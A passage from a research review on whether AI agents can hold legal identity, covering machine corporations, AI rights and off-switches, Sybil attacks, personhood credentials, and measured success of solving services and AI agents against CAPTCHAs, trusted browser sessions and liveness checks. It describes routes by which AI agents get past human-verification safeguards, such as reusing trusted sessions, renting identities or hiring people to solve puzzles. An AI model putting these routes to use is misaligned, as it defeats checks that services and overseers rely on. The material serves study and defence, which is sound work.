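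A company with no responsible human can be fined or dissolved, but nobody can be sent to prison, and copying weakens the penalties that remain. Suppose that breaking a rule earns $1 million and carries a 10% chance of a $5 million fine. The expected fine is $500,000, so a company run only for profit would break the rule. Human managers face the same calculation plus a 10% chance of prosecution, which may be enough to stop them. If the machine corporation has also moved all but $1 million out of reach, its expected fine falls to $100,000.

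Prosecutors would also have trouble proving intent, since the evidence might lie in millions of documents of machine reasoning. Delaware's draft partly addresses this by presuming that an AI agent intended its actions and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. Its approval process would also make mass copying difficult, because each innovation needs a separate application and a committee decision. The scenario is therefore a stronger objection to ordinary companies under software control, and to permissive registries abroad, than to the Delaware trial. It is still a thought experiment, and Markovic cautions that Hoel and Aguirre are arguing for one side.

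Hoel and Aguirre's main remedy is to require every company to name at least one person who really controls it and answers for its conduct. They would also set up a national registry linking each AI agent to a human supervisor, and would forbid AI reasoning in forms that people cannot read. Updated international anti-money-laundering standards could cut machine corporations off from banks.

Hoel and Aguirre admit that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human, which is again the problem of the recruited human. Punishing such a person would not help, according to the forum essay *Machine organizations*, because jailing an officer who does none of the work does not change how the organisation functions.

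Rules on nominees, who hold a position on someone else's behalf, help somewhat. FATF now expects countries to prevent the misuse of nominee directors and shareholders. One approach, according to Chambers' *Transparency, licensing or prohibition*, requires nominees to disclose their status and name whoever appointed them. An honest nominee for an AI would have no natural person to name, which should alert the registry, but a dishonest one could claim to be in charge, as nominees for human criminals already do. Heavy penalties would make dishonest nominees more expensive to hire, and might persuade some to take real control.

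### The case for giving AI some rights

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *AI rights for human safety*. They start from the possibility that future AI systems will pursue goals that humans do not share. Each side would then have reason to fear the other, because humans might shut the AI down and the AI might act first to prevent it. Neither could trust a promise of peace, because nothing would enforce it.

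One proposal is to give AIs a limited set of economic rights: making contracts, owning property, and suing and being sued. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) compares these to the rights of corporations. An AI that can trade gains from each exchange and expects to gain more from later ones, income it would lose if it attacked its trading partners. Courts could also fine an AI that owns property, which could influence it even though prison cannot.

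The disagreement depends partly on whether courts could still seize an AI's assets. The threat of losing them could deter wrongdoing even without a human to imprison, but that deterrent fails, as Hoel and Aguirre describe, if the AI can move its wealth to a thousand sister companies. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) adds the objection that humans could hide behind AI entities, leaving victims to claim against a "person" that owns nothing. Delaware's capital requirement responds to that worry, but how well it does so depends on the amount required, which nobody has set yet.

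*How to Count AIs* proposes an intermediate design, the "A-corp", a company that AIs run but humans create and ultimately own. The company gives outsiders one lasting identity to deal with, even if the models and copies inside it keep changing, and it ties the AIs' actions to particular human owners. This would help a counterparty decide whom to sue, provided the registered owner is genuine.

Critics also fear that giving AIs rights would prevent humans from switching off a dangerous one. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that humans could lawfully and reversibly suspend even an AI with fundamental rights, much as the law already balances human rights against public safety. They concede that permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

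### Public office

Corporate-style rights do not include political rights such as voting or holding public office. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too?* distinguishes "thin" personhood, which covers property, contracts and lawsuits, from the "thick" personhood of human citizens, which includes the vote. The rules for public office assume the thick kind. The US Constitution requires a president to be a natural-born citizen who is at least 35 and has lived in the country for 14 years. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible for parliament, which is open only to citizens. Such rules seldom mention humans explicitly, but software cannot meet them because it has no citizenship.

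Albania nevertheless announced an AI minister, Diella, in September 2025. Diella had begun that year as a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal. Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of the new cabinet and said it would take over public procurement and free it of corruption. In a video that the government played in parliament, Diella's avatar argued that the constitution refers to duties and accountability, not to flesh and blood.

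The legal arrangement was more conventional than the announcement, because the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and operating the virtual minister. A human therefore held the powers of the post and had to provide any signature it required. Parliament approved the government despite protests from the opposition, which called the appointment unconstitutional.

In October 2025 Rama announced that Diella would have 83 "children", AI assistants for the governing party's members of parliament. In December prosecutors placed the head of the state agency that built Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The actress who had lent the avatar her face and voice went to court in 2026 over the use of her likeness.

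In 2024, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, on a promise to let a chatbot called VIC, which used OpenAI's technology, make all the decisions. Miller would attend the meetings and sign the papers. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that a chatbot was not a qualified elector and could not run. Local officials kept Miller on the ballot under his own name, since he was an eligible human and the law did not restrict how he would make decisions. He received about 3% of the vote in the August primary and was eliminated.

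Miller's promise would not have been legally binding, so as mayor he could have ignored VIC at any time, and voters could not have sued to make him obey it. He also depended on OpenAI, which supplied the model. During the campaign, OpenAI cut off his access for breaking its rules on political use, and he had to rebuild the chatbot.

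## What theory says about limiting each person to one identity

Company law and KYC rules usually require a human name on file but seldom limit how many names one operator can collect. Voting and benefit systems need such a limit, and so do websites if their bans are to last. Computer scientists worked on this problem long before AI agents, which are easy to copy, made it more pressing.

### Why one participant can pose as many

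*The Sybil Attack* (2002), by the Microsoft researcher John Douceur, proved that a network with no central authority to certify identities cannot, under realistic conditions, stop one participant from posing as many. Douceur had file-storage networks in mind. These keep copies of data on several machines so that one bad machine can do little harm, but the copies give no protection if those machines are really one machine using several names.

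The proof assumes a network much more reliable and secure than the internet, where every message arrives and nobody can flood the network with traffic or break encryption. Even so, a participant sees the others only as names that send messages. To find out whether two names belong to different parties, it can ask an authority, run its own tests, or trust names it has already accepted. Douceur removed the authority and examined what the other two methods can achieve.

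A test can show that two names belong to different parties only if it requires a task that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the network wants to admit can pass as ρ participants (rounded down). If a puzzle is easy enough for an old laptop, a data centre can solve it thousands of times over. The network must also test all names at the same time. If it tests them one after another, the attacker can reuse the same computer and collect names without limit.

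Vouching has similar problems. If the network accepts any name that q accepted names vouch for, an attacker who controls q names can vouch for any number of others. If honest participants run their tests at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can present one name to the first q of them, a second name to the next q, and so on. With 1,000 honest participants and 10 vouchers required per name, the attacker gets 100 names.

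A network could avoid these problems if its participants had nearly equal resources, tested every identity at the same time, and accepted an identity only if the number of participants vouching for it exceeded the number of dishonest participants. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large system.

CAPTCHAs fit the same model, with human attention as the scarce resource. One person can solve a limited number of puzzles an hour, which kept ρ low for an attacker working alone. Once software can solve the puzzles, ρ depends on how much computing the attacker can afford.

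Douceur also warned that some networks depend on an authority without their designers realising it. A network that treats each internet address as a separate participant relies on the bodies that hand out addresses, which may change their practices for reasons unrelated to the network.

### Issuers, social graphs and pseudonym parties

The most direct response is to accept an authority that issues one credential per person. The issuer can rely on existing documents, such as passports, or on biometric scans.

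Biometric comparison becomes harder as more people enrol. Ford considers an iris scanner that wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. That is accurate enough to unlock a phone, but in a database of a billion people, an honest new applicant would match about 10,000 strangers. A large system therefore has to combine several irises and fingerprints and decide how many matches count as a duplicate. If it requires few matches, it turns honest people away, and if it requires many, some people can enrol twice.

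Other systems try to do without an issuer. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020) reviewed protocols in which members vouch for each other or vote on who is genuine, and saw them as a possible answer to who verifies the verifier. Some researchers also analyse the social graph, the map of who is connected to whom. An attacker can easily create a thousand false accounts and link them to one another, but has to fool somebody to get each link to a genuine member. A dense cluster with few links to the rest of the graph is therefore suspicious.

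Ford objects that a sensible attacker would not build such a cluster. False accounts that each have a few links, all to real people, leave no pattern for the analysis to find, and many users accept requests from strangers. Vouching is also limited to what friends have seen, so they can confirm that someone exists or plays the piano, but not that the person has no second account among people they have never met. Asking them to try would also threaten privacy, since people have good reasons to keep parts of their lives separate.

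Ford's own proposal, the pseudonym party, comes close to meeting Douceur's conditions. Everyone has exactly one body, so ρ is 1, and closing the doors everywhere at the same moment tests all the participants at once. Dishonest organisers could still invent extra attendees or use deepfake video to fabricate a whole event. Ford proposes that organisers publish the list of tokens, so that people present can compare its length with the size of the crowd. Volunteers from other cities, assigned by secret lottery, would also attend as witnesses.

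But the method is demanding. A worldwide event held at noon in one place happens at 3 a.m. in another, and anyone in prison or at work misses it. Tokens expire at the next event, so people have to keep attending.

### What a personhood credential promises

Adler and colleagues take the first route, with trusted issuers, and define a personhood credential by two requirements. First, each issuer gives a person at most one credential, checks for earlier enrolment, and either lets credentials expire or periodically checks who holds them. Second, the credential must provide unlinkable pseudonymity, which means that a holder appears under a different pseudonym at each service, and the issuer and the services cannot connect those pseudonyms through the credential, even if they pool their records.

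The limit applies to each issuer separately, so a person who enrols with three issuers can hold three credentials. Adler and colleagues accept this because a single issuer could shut people out or abuse its position, and because three identities are far less useful than a hundred to someone running a large deception.

The credential relies on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. Enrolment itself need not happen offline, since a passport already reflects an earlier in-person process.

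Both assumptions have limits. Cryptography relies on certain mathematical problems that nobody has found a fast way to solve, but nobody has proved that no fast way exists. The offline assumption can fail without any technical advance, because an AI can pay a person to appear in its place.

### From enrolment to a refused second account

Adler and colleagues sketch one way to build such a credential:

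1. The applicant's phone generates a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key. The issuer checks that the applicant is a person who has not enrolled before, then adds the public key to its list. It can mark a passport number as used without recording which key went with it.
2. When the person opens an account somewhere, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the service that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Here the statement is "I hold a private key that matches one of the public keys on the list".
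3. The phone also sends a nullifier, a number computed from the credential and the name of the service.
4. The service stores the nullifier. If the same person asks for a second account, the phone produces the same number and the service refuses.

In a simple version, the nullifier is H(s, v), where s is the holder's secret, v is the name of the service and H is a function that nobody can practically reverse. The same s and v always give the same result, so the service can detect a second use. A different v gives a number that looks unrelated, so two services cannot match their records. The issuer cannot compute the nullifier either, because it never learns s. The zero-knowledge proof must also show that the holder computed the nullifier this way, or a cheat could send a random number each time.

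Blind signatures offer another way to separate enrolment from use. *anonymous credentials an illustrated primer* (2026) compares the result to a club wristband: the doorman sees a guest's identity document, but the bar staff see only the band. In a simplified version based on the RSA method, the phone turns a random token into a number h and hides it by multiplying it by b^e. Here b is a secret random number and e is part of the issuer's public key. The issuer signs by raising what it receives to its private exponent d:

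(h · b^e)^d = h^d · b (mod N)

N is the other part of the public key. The phone then divides by b, which leaves h^d, a valid signature on a token that the issuer has never seen. Any site can check the signature, but neither the site nor the issuer can use it to identify the token's owner. The site keeps a record of the token so that nobody can use it there twice.

Nullifiers support bans better than single-use tokens do. A nullifier works as a lasting pseudonym, so a service can refuse a banned person who returns. A banned person with a supply of single-use tokens can return by using another.

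Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) give such schemes a more rigorous basis in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*. They specify "ideal functionalities", which describe how a perfectly trustworthy intermediary would behave, and construct protocols that achieve the same security without one. The properties they specify include resistance to Sybil attacks and unlinkability across contexts.

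Their framework combines personhood credentials from trusted authorities with relationship credentials that people issue to one another. The relationship credentials record reputation and real-world contact, while evidence of uniqueness still comes from the authorities, which fits Douceur's result. The guarantee of uniqueness therefore applies only among the people an issuer covers. Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* lists companies, universities and communities as possible issuers, each confirming that a holder is unique among its own members. Someone who belongs to several could hold a credential from each.

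### A design built on the EU identity wallet

*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes using an authority that already exists. EU law requires every member state to offer its residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. The wallet holds a signed set of identification data unique to each person within that state. A website could request this data directly, but it would first have to register with the authorities, and different sites could recognise the same visitor.

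Porcelli therefore puts one registered issuer between the wallet and the sites. Once per period, the wallet shows the issuer that its owner holds valid identification data. The issuer blind-signs k tokens, which the owner's browser stores. The browser uses one token to start a session at a participating site, which reveals only that some person vouches for the visitor's software. Network addresses can still link visits, and an issuer that compares times with a site may be able to guess who has just collected tokens.

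If a site accepts m issuers, the number N of separate visitors that one person can appear to be in one period has an upper limit:

N ≤ k₁ + k₂ + … + kₘ

With three issuers that each grant five tokens, one person can appear as at most 15 different visitors. This holds only if every issuer is honest and each person has a single pseudonym at each issuer. The second condition does not currently hold, because the current technical plans require wallets to let a user hold several pseudonyms at one issuer, and to delete a pseudonym and get another. Each new pseudonym brings five more tokens, so the formula does not limit how many visitors one person can appear as.

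The wallet's planners still require a limited pseudonym, but their current concept does not support one. The issuer could count the identification data instead, but it would have to recognise the same data at every visit, which is the kind of tracking the design is meant to avoid.

### What a rented identity costs

Like other checks at enrolment, these schemes do not show who controls the account now. *zk-X509* (2026), a paper on using government and corporate certificates on blockchains, states that no cryptographic mechanism can stop a user from willingly letting someone else use a credential. In Idena, an early online proof-of-personhood system, puppeteers rented keys from participants.

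Suppose an operator recruits P people, each of whom enrols with all m issuers that a service accepts and receives k identities from each. The operator then controls P·m·k identities. If each person charges a rent of r, the total cost is P·r, and each identity costs

P·r / (P·m·k) = r / (m·k)

Take 1,000 recruits who charge $30 each, so that the operator always spends $30,000:

| Issuers accepted (m) | Identities per issuer (k) | Identities controlled | Cost of each |
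|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | $30 |
| 3 | 1 | 3,000 | $10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15,000 | $2 |

The rent in this example is invented, and a real rent would change with the limit. Someone with five identities can rent out four and keep one, but someone with only one loses their own access by renting it out and will probably ask for more money. Adler and colleagues add that strict limits leave fewer credentials for sale, which should also push up the price. Lowering k therefore raises the operator's costs because each recruit supplies fewer identities and charges more.

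These limits matter most when an attack needs many accounts, as in rigging a poll or flooding a forum. They do much less against an AI agent that needs one account to rent a server or find freelance work, because the agent needs only one willing person and pays at most r.

### What raises the rent, and what that costs in privacy

A service can lower m by accepting fewer issuers, but this gives the remaining issuers more power. Adler and colleagues suggest choosing issuers whose members don't overlap, such as two states that each require residence. The service can then accept many issuers while most people qualify for only one. Issuers could also check with each other whether an applicant's document has already been used to get a credential, but people who chose one issuer to avoid another would then lose some of that separation.

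Short expiry makes buying credentials a recurring expense. If credentials last a month, an operator who needs them for a year has to pay the recruits 12 times or keep them cooperating in some other way. But honest holders must also renew every month, and each renewal adds an entry to the issuer's records.

Checking the holder's face during use demands more of the recruit, who has to be available whenever the service runs a check. *BioBind* (2026) describes two approaches at World, which enrols people by scanning their irises. One compares faces on the user's own phone. The other, still a draft, compares them in a sealed part of a cloud server and ties the result to the user's credential and the particular request, so an old result can't be reused for a new login, but the software on that server handles the raw face images. A recruit who is paid to stay by the phone could still pass either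 check.

Locking keys inside a smart card prevents a recruit from selling copies, but the recruit can still lend out the card, and everyone else has to carry one too. *zk-X509* also argues that certificates with legal force probably deter lending better than purely cryptographic ones, because the holder may be liable for their misuse. This deterrent works only if somebody can trace the holder, so it conflicts with anonymity.

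Porcelli mentions two cryptographic deterrents that keep honest users anonymous. One reveals the owner's identity after more than a set number of uses in one context. The other makes renting dangerous for the seller, because a buyer who gets help spending a token may be able to steal the secret behind it. The token standard in Porcelli's design includes neither, and adding either would require changing the wallet.

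Ford proposes using fake tokens to deter vote-buying. At a pseudonym party, each attendee would enter a private booth and receive one real token and several fakes. Only the attendee would know which was real. Someone paid to attend could hand over a fake, vote with the real token and keep the money, so a buyer who expects this has little reason to pay.

This works for voting because the system can silently ignore votes cast with fake tokens. It would not work for opening accounts, where the buyer finds out at once whether the token was accepted. The booths also require supervision, and attendees may have to leave their phones outside so that nobody can pay them to film the process.

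### Why some designs admit AI on purpose

Adler and colleagues do not want to prevent all delegation, because that would also stop people from using AI assistants. They suggest that an agent could show it acts for a credential holder without revealing who the holder is. If the agent caused harm and the holder did nothing about it, a service could suspend the holder's credential. The service could also detect when several agents belong to one person, such as an auction seller who runs a dozen bidders to push up the price.

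A service could still forbid delegation, but once a person had signed up, the service would have to detect the AI from its behaviour, such as activity at every hour of the day.

Porcelli goes further and makes tolerance of delegation one of the five properties the design must satisfy. A person may let a program browse within their own quota, and the design excludes only programs that no person vouches for. An AI agent with a token from a consenting adult is therefore allowed in, as intended. A rented token looks the same to the site as a delegated one, because the site receives no information about the person or any payment. The program can use up the person's quota but cannot exceed it.

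Suspension is also a limited form of accountability. It can keep a person and their agents off one service, but it does not compensate anyone they have harmed. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a victim cannot learn whom to sue from a personhood credential alone.

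## Controlled tests of CAPTCHAs

In 2003 the computer scientist Luis von Ahn and three co-authors proposed basing every CAPTCHA on a problem that AI researchers had tried and failed to solve, much as cryptography relies on unsolved mathematical problems. Under their definition, most people must be able to pass the test, and any program that passes it more often than a set rate must provide a way to solve the underlying problem.

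Either outcome would then be useful, because websites would have a working test if no program passed, and AI would have advanced if one did. This helped AI researchers more than websites, which lost a test with each advance. Programs learned to read distorted letters and then to recognise objects in photographs, and each time designers had to find another unsolved problem. The definition also leaves out a simpler attack, paying a person to solve the puzzle.

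### Early measurements

By 2010, firms were selling human labour to solve CAPTCHAs. Marti Motoyama and co-authors studied these firms, and Porcelli cites their lowest price as about one dollar per thousand CAPTCHAs. Motoyama's team proposed judging a CAPTCHA by comparing the price of a solution with the value of what the CAPTCHA protects. At a dollar per thousand, a CAPTCHA adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of a false account. A 2023 test of GPT-4 showed that AI agents can also use hired people to solve CAPTCHAs.

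Andrew Searles and co-authors compared how well people and programs solved CAPTCHAs in 2023. About 1,400 participants solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds then in use. On distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and were right 50% to 84% of the time, while programs took less than a second and were right 99.8% of the time. The comparison is rough because the figures for programs came from other researchers' experiments. But the gap is so wide that making the text harder would probably have stopped people before it stopped programs.

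In 2024 Andreas Plesner and two co-authors tested Google's reCAPTCHA v2, which asks users to pick out pictures of objects such as buses and bicycles. Their image-recognition program passed every time, and Porcelli notes that it needed no more attempts than a person. Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, add that the program skipped puzzles about objects it had not learned to recognise. Google's system also checked how much the program looked like an ordinary user and set more puzzles when it looked less like one, with the median rising from 2 to as many as 13.

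### From puzzles to scores

Websites have long judged visitors by their network address. Porcelli notes that people who share an address with many others, such as users of the anonymity network Tor, face the most CAPTCHA challenges. Some sites also accept evidence about the device. Apple's phones and computers can skip certain CAPTCHAs by presenting a token that certifies the hardware, although the token doesn't show that a person is using the device.

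Google's reCAPTCHA v3 shows no puzzle. It gives each session a score from 0 to 1, based on signals from the browser and the visitor's behaviour, and by default a score above 0.5 passes. Cloudflare's Turnstile also checks the browser in the background. Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, attribute the move away from puzzles largely to the customers that websites lose when they make people solve them.

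They also examined the landing pages of about 350,000 popular sites and found one of four major CAPTCHA services on 35,786 of them. About two-thirds of those sites used reCAPTCHA v3. The true number of sites with CAPTCHAs is higher, because sites usually put them on sign-up or payment pages.

### Seven solving services and six agents

Ousat and colleagues built seven protected login pages and kept them online for more than eight months so that the defences would receive ordinary traffic. They bought CAPTCHA solutions from seven commercial services, some of which use human workers, and ran 100 trials of each service on each page it supported. A trial counted as a success only if the CAPTCHA provider's system accepted the result.

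| Defence | Services that support it | Success rate | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2 | 7 of 7 | 100% | 49–53 seconds |
| Turnstile | 6 of 7 | 100% | 14–17 seconds |
| hCaptcha, easy puzzles | 2 of 7 | 100% | 55 seconds |
| hCaptcha, hard puzzles | 2 of 7 | 58% and 100% | 93 seconds |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 7 of 7 | 0–63%, average 23% | 18 seconds |

Prices ran from $0.10 to $5.00 per thousand solutions, so the market is about as cheap as it was in 2010.

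The 23% average makes reCAPTCHA v3 look stronger than it is against someone who can choose a supplier and retry. The most successful service lists prices of $1.80 to $3.00 per thousand. If those prices cover reCAPTCHA v3, a buyer who also pays for failures would spend about $3 to $5 per thousand accepted results.

The researchers also tested six off-the-shelf browsing agents, with 20 attempts each per defence. One agent failed every attempt. Another, Perplexity's Comet, declined to fill in the login forms, citing concerns about bypassing authentication. Two agents with built-in CAPTCHA solving got past both hCaptcha and reCAPTCHA v2. Some of the others found the puzzle but could not complete it. Only one agent consistently passed reCAPTCHA v3.

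A further experiment suggests that the others lacked a trusted browsing session, not intelligence. Ousat and colleagues gave two agent programs a session that Google's system already trusted, then changed the AI model behind them. The agents completed between 55% and 99% of their logins, depending on the combination of program and model, but every completed login passed with a score of at least 0.9. The agents could also reuse the trusted session with no measurable extra cost per attempt. A score may therefore impose most of its cost on an attacker once, at the start, rather than for every account as a puzzle does.

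### What general AI models can solve

In 2025, solving CAPTCHAs with a general-purpose model could still cost far more than paying a solving service. Halligan, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, passed 60.7% of challenges across 26 kinds of CAPTCHA. Salman and Bicakci put its cost at $24 per thousand, nearly five times the highest price in the 2026 test of services. Their own system runs a freely available model on the user's hardware, so it has no fee per puzzle. It passed all 100 sessions on Google's public demonstration page for reCAPTCHA v2, with a median time of 35 seconds.

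A model's success depends heavily on the task in the puzzle. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, had eight models attempt ten kinds of interactive puzzle on simulated web pages. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% on clean pages, and the worst solved 9%. Claude's success rate fell to 79% when irrelevant or misleading content surrounded the puzzles, and to 62% on harder versions of five of the puzzles.

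Scores dropped most when the system also checked the action trace, the record of clicks and drags that led to the answer. On the eight kinds of puzzle that allowed this check, Claude fell from 88% to 24%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 45%. The models often identified the right answer but did not reach it through actions the rules accepted. Song and colleagues wrote those rules and did not try to reproduce a full commercial detection system, so the scores do not predict how often an agent would get past a real one.

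Even without a trace check, models still do poorly on some puzzles. In a separate test that Ousat and colleagues describe, seven models scored below 20% on six kinds of puzzle that required exact positions, clicks in the right order or counting among clutter. Developers are now training agents on such tasks. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a general agent model trained partly on 70 types of computer-generated CAPTCHA.

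### How long a new defence lasts

The trace check became much less effective within four months. In October 2026, *Correct Answers, Closed Gates*, by an overlapping team (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026), reported success rates of up to 80% on trace-checked puzzles, compared with 45% in June. The October test used nine kinds of puzzle instead of eight, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

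Salman and Bicakci simulated a longer contest of 12 rounds, each representing a month. In every round, the website altered its pictures to mislead the solving program, which then learned from them. The program's accuracy sometimes fell almost to zero, but after retraining it recovered to an average of 60% to 64% per picture, so the website never gained a lasting advantage.

The "months" in this simulation are only labels, so it does not show that a new defence would last a month. A separate single-round test gives a better idea of the delay. Most of the recovery in that test came from the first 2,000 or so pictures, roughly what 200 puzzles would supply. The program took 17 seconds per puzzle on Google's page, so it could collect that many pictures in about an hour, although retraining would take more time.

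### Puzzles designed to resist AI

In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that leading models solved older logic puzzles 80% to 100% of the time. They designed 27 new kinds of CAPTCHA that rely on abilities such as following motion, judging depth and dragging objects precisely. People solved 98.8% of the new puzzles, in 31 seconds on average, while the best agent solved 5.9%.

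Part of that gap comes from how the researchers chose the puzzles. They kept a puzzle type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of the samples and people solved more than 90%. Other models also did badly, but all of them date from around the end of 2025. The result shows that designers can find tasks that current models fail, but not how long those tasks will stay hard.

Liu and colleagues also argue that attacks would be ruinously expensive, since running GPT-5.2 on their test cost $3,122. That argument is weak because the cheapest model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 3.2% of 519 puzzles for $6.50 in total, or about 17 successes at roughly 40 cents each. Each success still cost some 80 times the highest price that solving services charge for a CAPTCHA, so an attacker would do better to hire people, who find the new puzzles easy.

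Maleki, Sainz and Legarda (2026), in *Human Challenge Oracle*, accept that attackers will hire people and try to make them pay repeatedly. Every account would have to pass a new challenge in each period, within seconds, or become inactive. If an attacker has m workers and each can solve at most τ challenges per period, the number of accounts s that the attacker can keep active has a limit:

s ≤ m · τ

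Maleki and colleagues gave thirty people four kinds of challenge, such as reading a random phrase aloud or following moving targets. People passed 85% to 100% of the challenges, depending on the kind, and took 6 to 15 seconds on average. Publicly available models passed between almost none and 18%, and often failed because they answered too slowly. The researchers did not adapt the models to the tasks, and they call the results illustrative.

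The formula assumes that programs contribute almost nothing. An 18% pass rate does not support that assumption if an account can try repeatedly, because a program with that rate has an 86% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts.

Hiring people to solve the challenges could also stay cheap. Suppose each account faces one 15-second challenge an hour, at staggered times, and a worker earns $3 an hour. One worker could then keep 240 accounts active, at just over a cent per account per hour. If the site challenged every account at the same moment, as Idena did with its puzzles, a worker could serve only one or two, but honest users would also all have to be at their screens at that moment.

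Any such scheme also needs alternatives for people who cannot see, hear or move well enough to do the tasks, and an attacker can choose whichever alternative is easiest for a machine. None of the designs has yet been used at scale. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey that includes Liu and colleagues' puzzles, classifies CAPTCHAs based on reasoning as laboratory or external tests rather than operational systems.

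### What happens after the CAPTCHA

For now, a CAPTCHA mainly adds expense and delay. At $5 per thousand CAPTCHAs, an operator who wants a million accounts must pay $5,000, which may be enough to make low-value spam unprofitable, but an AI agent that needs one account pays half a cent and waits a minute or two.

None of these experiments followed an account after it passed the check. Ousat and colleagues stopped at a successful login on their own pages, Salman and Bicakci's live test used a demonstration page, and the tests of new puzzles involved no real accounts. A commercial site can then ask for a phone number or payment card, watch what the account does, and close it a week later. A service that passes every CAPTCHA might therefore still produce accounts that seldom last long enough to be useful.

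## Laboratory tests of document and face checks

Opening a bank account online usually requires a check of an identity document and a selfie. The check combines three tests: whether the document is genuine, whether the face matches the portrait on it, and whether the selfie shows a live person. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate subsystems.

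An AI system acting alone has to get past the liveness check whatever document it uses, because it has no face to show.

### Fakes shown to the camera and fakes fed into the system

In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a fake, such as a printed card, a screen or a mask. An injection attack puts the fake straight into the data instead. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a specification from the European standards committee CEN, gives a deepfake video of a victim's face as an example.

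The difference between presentation and injection attacks matters more for AI than for human fraudsters. In a presentation attack, somebody has to make a mask, for example, and hold it in front of a phone, but an injection attack consists entirely of data. Injection is also easier to repeat. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics warn that an attacker who gets false data into a system once can do it again in volume, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Yet the government trials of liveness products described below measured only presentation attacks, which software is less able to carry out alone.

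### What a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing how well a product detects presentation attacks. A laboratory makes several types of fake, shows each one to the product many times and counts how often the product accepts it. The laboratory reports the rate for each type separately, because an average could hide the fact that a product stops every printed photograph but accepts most masks. Genuine users also try the product, and the laboratory counts how many of them the product rejects.

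*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) gives the standard's names for these two figures: the attack presentation classification error rate, which is the false acceptance rate for this kind of test, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate, which is the false rejection rate. The standard specifies how to measure them but sets no pass mark. Certification schemes add their own limits and set how much time and money testers may spend on each fake.

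If a product stops all 150 fakes of one type in a test, its actual false acceptance rate for that type could still be as high as about 2% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, roughly 3 divided by 150).

Results for one type of fake are a poor guide to results for another. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, by Ngan, Grother and Hom, evaluated 82 passive liveness algorithms for NIST in 2023. Passive algorithms analyse an ordinary image, without asking the user to do something such as blink or turn their head. One algorithm made almost no errors on printed photographs and screen replays, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among ‘extremely accurate’ leaders in NIST PAD test*. But in the test with realistic silicone masks, only three algorithms rejected fewer than 5% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for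 PAD face biometric ID verification*.

A certificate under ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not show whether a product can detect injected video, because the standard does not cover it. The European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers injection attacks but not presentation attacks. Evaluators pair each fake with a method of delivering it, and rate each attack by the time, expertise, equipment and access it requires. They also test whether the product accepts genuine users. The specification does not cover the assessment of cryptographic protections.

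In July 2026, CEN/TS 18099 was still the only specification of its kind in operation. An international standard based on it, ISO/IEC 25456, was in development. Another European standards body, ETSI, has an identity-proofing specification, TS 119 461, that already requires suppliers to test their defences against injection and document the results.

Documents need another test. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies authentication products, sets separate criteria in its *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2024) for how often a check accepts forged documents and how often it rejects genuine ones. A supplier that advertises a "certified" identity check may have passed only one of these tests.

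### The Homeland Security trials

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run the most detailed public trials of commercial products, at a test facility in Maryland. It used code names for the products in the published results, although some suppliers later identified themselves.

In the first round, DHS tested 12 products on 1,000 genuine state identity cards and 1,000 fakes. It withheld the detailed results to avoid helping fraudsters, but Arun Vemury, who directs its biometrics centre, said "the error rates were quite large", according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*. DHS recommended choosing products with error rates below 10%. NIST included that recommendation in its proofing guidelines, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, so the guidelines'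 limit of 1 in 10 for document inspection reflects what available products could achieve.

DHS published more about the second round, the Remote Identity Validation Rally of 2025. The table draws on three Biometric Update reports: *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* and *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

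| Test | Products | Among the best results | Among the worst results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 7 | One product met the strictest target for stopping fakes and the basic one for accepting genuine cards | One accepted over 10% of fakes and rejected over 97% of genuine cards |
| Face match | 16 | Under 0.01% of random impostors accepted, under 0.08% of genuine users rejected | Three rejected over half of genuine users |
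| Active liveness | 6 | No fakes accepted, about 6% of genuine users rejected | Three accepted too many fakes to meet even the basic limit |
| Passive liveness | 12 | 1.7% of fakes accepted, under 0.5% of genuine users rejected | Eleven accepted too many fakes to meet the basic limit |

Document inspection was the weakest part. Five of the seven products accepted too many fakes to meet the basic limit. The product that rejected the fewest genuine cards, 0.6%, accepted 13.8% of the fakes.

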